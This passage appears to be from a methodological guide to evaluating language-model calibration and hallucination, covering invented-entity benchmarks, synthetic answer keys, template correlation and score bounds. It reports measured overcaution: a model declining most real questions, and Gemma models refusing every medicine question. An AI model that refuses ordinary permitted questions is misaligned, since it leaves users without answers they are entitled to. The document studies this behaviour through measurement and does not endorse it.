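Some benchmarks openly use invented entities. The NonExistentRefusal test in HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, makes up names in two ways. In one part, a program mixes words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checks that the result isn't in a database. This produced 8,000 items, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". In the other part, language models invent businesses, events and products, and a web search checks that nothing by that name turns up. Models often recognize names they invented themselves, so two models propose names and a third combines them.

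These checks are good but can miss things that exist. A small bookshop may have no web presence, and a real species missing from a database could be mistaken for an invented one.

The score is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of replies that treat the invented thing as real. It ranged from 2% to 95% across 13 models and the two parts of the test. The models are now old, but their results show why a test like this also needs real questions. The last column comes from another HalluLens test, on facts from Wikipedia:

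| Model | Invented things accepted as real | Real questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5% | 1.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B seems good at spotting invented items, but it also declines most questions about real ones. Google's Gemma models refused every question about invented medicines because they refuse to discuss medicines at all. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a newer test with invented concepts, models that often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones. Models hallucinated more often when asked what an invented concept means (33.4% of questions) than when asked whether it exists (16.2%).

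Before computing a Brier score on synthetic items, the tester has to decide what the confidence refers to. Suppose a model replies that there is no such animal as Penapis lusitanica and adds "95%". If the figure is the probability that this reply is right, the label is 1 and the score is 0.0025. If the program treats every denial as a failure to answer and labels it 0, the score is 0.9025. Another model might give the same reply with "5%", meaning that it is almost sure it knows nothing about the animal. Its score would be 0.9025 with a label of 1 and 0.0025 with a label of 0.

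The simplest rule is to ask for the probability that the reply is correct and to count "it doesn't exist" as the correct answer. A plain "I don't know" is also a good response here and counts as an abstention.

*Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* shows how much hallucination rates depend on what counts as a hallucination. Münch, Safaei and colleagues gave 57 models 200 invented names for bacteria and asked how much each model knew about them: limited, intermediate or extensive. When only "intermediate" and "extensive" counted as hallucinations, the rates ran from under 1% for the best models to about 65% for the worst. When "limited" counted as a partial hallucination, the top of the range rose to about 92%. But one of the three prompts gave no option for admitting ignorance, so "limited" was the most modest answer available. And 50 of the names, such as "Escherichia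 phantasmus", combined an invented species with a real genus, which a model may know something about.

### Answer keys written by a model

A fallback may also use a language model to write the missing questions and answers. The quality of the answer key then depends on whether the model had a source. For HalluLens's Wikipedia questions, a model writes a question from a section of an article and then answers it using the same section. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of these answers and found 97.2% correct, an error rate close to the 3% estimated for SimpleQA.

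When a model writes an answer key without a source, the key includes the model's errors. Suppose a tenth of the model's answers are wrong and it gives the same answers when tested. It will score 100% on its own key, while a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%.

More careful work has also found evidence of such favouritism. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write and grade machine-translation tests, and each model was biased enough to rank itself first. Part of the bias came from the test questions alone, because each model's questions had a recognizable style. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally do better on benchmarks they generated, with an average bias of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another.

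### Repeated templates

Generated questions often share a template, such as "What is the capital of X?" for 50 countries, so a model's results on them tend to be correlated, as with SimpleQA's questions about Colombian municipalities. If n questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of questions is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Fifty questions from one template, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, are equivalent to about two independent questions (50 / 25.5). With the same correlation within each template, ten templates of five questions each would be equivalent to about 17.

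Generating more questions may not help. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from a university faculty's web pages and documents. A random 165 of them covered 93% of the topics in the full set. Most of the rest covered the same topics using other pages.

### Synthetic and natural data compared

No study cited here measured how a fallback affected a published calibration score. The evidence below is indirect because it comes from data that researchers openly labelled as synthetic and usually prepared more carefully than a programmer prepares a fallback.

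Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, review tests of hallucination detectors and sort their data into three kinds. Natural data contains errors that models made during normal tasks. Semi-natural data also contains models' own errors, but researchers made those errors more likely, for example by withholding a document needed for the answer. In synthetic data, someone creates the errors on purpose. Doing so lets researchers balance the classes and cover rare errors, but it can leave traces unrelated to truth, so a detector that scores well on synthetic data may not score well on natural errors.

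HaluEval contains a well-known trace of this kind. To make its false answers, *HaluEval* (2023) told ChatGPT to write something plausible but wrong, with only about five more words than the right answer. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, found that the false answers to its questions averaged 66 characters and the right ones 14. Of the right answers, 90% were under 25 characters long, compared with 5% of the false ones. A rule that trusts only answers under 25 characters would therefore have an AUROC of 0.925 without knowing a single fact. Friel and Sanyal's own detector averaged 0.781 on data made from ordinary model answers. (They work for a company that sells hallucination detection and were introducing a rival set of benchmarks, but anyone can count the characters.)

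Newer data has the same weakness. In the 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions that *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines, the hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. But *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that models' naturally wrong answers also tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do. A tester should therefore compare any detector or confidence measure with a simple length rule on the same data.

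Synthetic questions also tend to be easier. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. They kept only questions that a researcher judged valid and on which at least two of three people agreed about the answer. On DROP, one of the two tests, GPT-4o's score for matching the reference answers was 61.7 on the original questions and 84.8 on the generated ones. The other four models scored 16 to 24 points higher on the generated questions.

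Kucia and Gawlik also found higher scores on generated questions than on real ones. They tested a system that looks for the right web page for a student's question. The page was among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the system's settings, but for only 53% to 55% of the questions that students had written. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have matched the system's best result on the students' questions, 54.5%.

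The difficulty of synthetic items depends on how they are made, and an easy fallback list is easy because nobody tried to make it hard. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) built hard problems out of simpler parts that a program could check separately, and the leading models of the time got only 40% to 60% right.

For comparing models, changes in rank matter more than changes in score. On CondaQA, the other test that Gill and colleagues recreated, GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of five models on the original questions and the highest on the generated ones. The original scores are all multiples of 1/116, which suggests that the original test had only 116 questions, so chance may account for some of the changes in rank.

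van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, separated two kinds of comparison. They studied systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model, using four collections of documents with about 100 human and 100 synthetic questions each. When the systems differed only in how they retrieved documents, the two sets of questions mostly ranked them alike. When the systems used different language models, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed. Calibration tests usually compare language models, so the second result is the more relevant. It rests on only five models, and the researchers did no significance tests.

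In Kucia and Gawlik's study, the settings that scored best on generated questions came second on the students' questions, with 52.7% against 54.5%. That difference is only three questions out of 165, so it shows that their advantage disappeared but not that the order reversed. These settings were still the slowest, so choosing them would have taken more time without improving the score.

### What synthetic items are good for

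Synthetic items let testers control things that they can't control with natural questions. HalluLens generates 5,000 new Wikipedia questions for each evaluation, so developers can't train on them in advance. It controls difficulty by sorting articles into ten levels according to how central they are in Wikipedia's network of links, and drawing 500 from each. Results varied by about one percentage point across three runs with different questions, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Invented names also provide a large supply of cases where the right response is almost certainly to decline or to deny that the thing exists, and such cases are hard to get from natural questions.

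Kucia and Gawlik recommend using both generated questions, to check that a system covers all its documents, and 50 to 100 questions from real users, to check that it handles short and vague requests. Nearly half of the students' questions had no single page that answered them, and the generated set included no questions of this kind.

A hard-coded fallback list has none of these advantages. Its questions are the same every time, and nobody has set their difficulty or mentioned them in the published result.

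### Rescoring and bounds

If the results record where each item came from, the tester can delete the fallback items and recompute every score. In the first example, this restores the figures for the 150 real questions. The tester should also try to run the 50 missing questions, because the ones that loaded may not be typical. For example, if the program replaced every row that contained an accented letter, the remaining questions will contain few French or Spanish names.

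Sometimes only the overall scores survive, but the fallback questions are still in the code. The tester can then put those questions to the same model and solve the mixture rule for the real score:

score on real questions = (measured score − f × score on fallback items) / (1 − f).

In the example, this gives an accuracy of (0.55 − 0.25 × 1) / 0.75 = 0.40. The method also works for the Brier score and the calibration gap, but not for AUROC, which requires the individual confidences and labels.

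If the fallback questions are lost too, the tester can still calculate bounds from their number. The model got somewhere between none and all of them right, so with a measured accuracy M, its accuracy on the real questions lies between

(M − f) / (1 − f) and M / (1 − f),

with any result below 0 or above 1 replaced by that limit. For a measured accuracy of 70%, the bounds are:

| Share of fallback items | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
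|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| 5% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| 25% | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 100% |

A few fallback items hardly affect accuracy, but if they make up a quarter of the test, the model's accuracy on the other items could lie anywhere in a 33-point range. If the tester is confident that the model got at least 90% of the fallback items right, the upper bound of that range drops from 93.3% to 63.3%. These bounds account only for the substitution, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

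The same formulas give bounds for the Brier score, because each answer's score also lies between 0 and 1. The model whose Brier score fell from 0.22 to 0.165 could have had any score from 0 to 0.22 on the real questions. The other model's score of 0.18 is within that range, so we can't tell from the surviving figures which model is better.

A tester who doesn't know how many items were fallbacks can't calculate useful bounds on the model's accuracy on the real questions. If up to 70% of the items could have been fallbacks, a measured accuracy of 70% is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100% on the real ones, and the tester has to run the test again.
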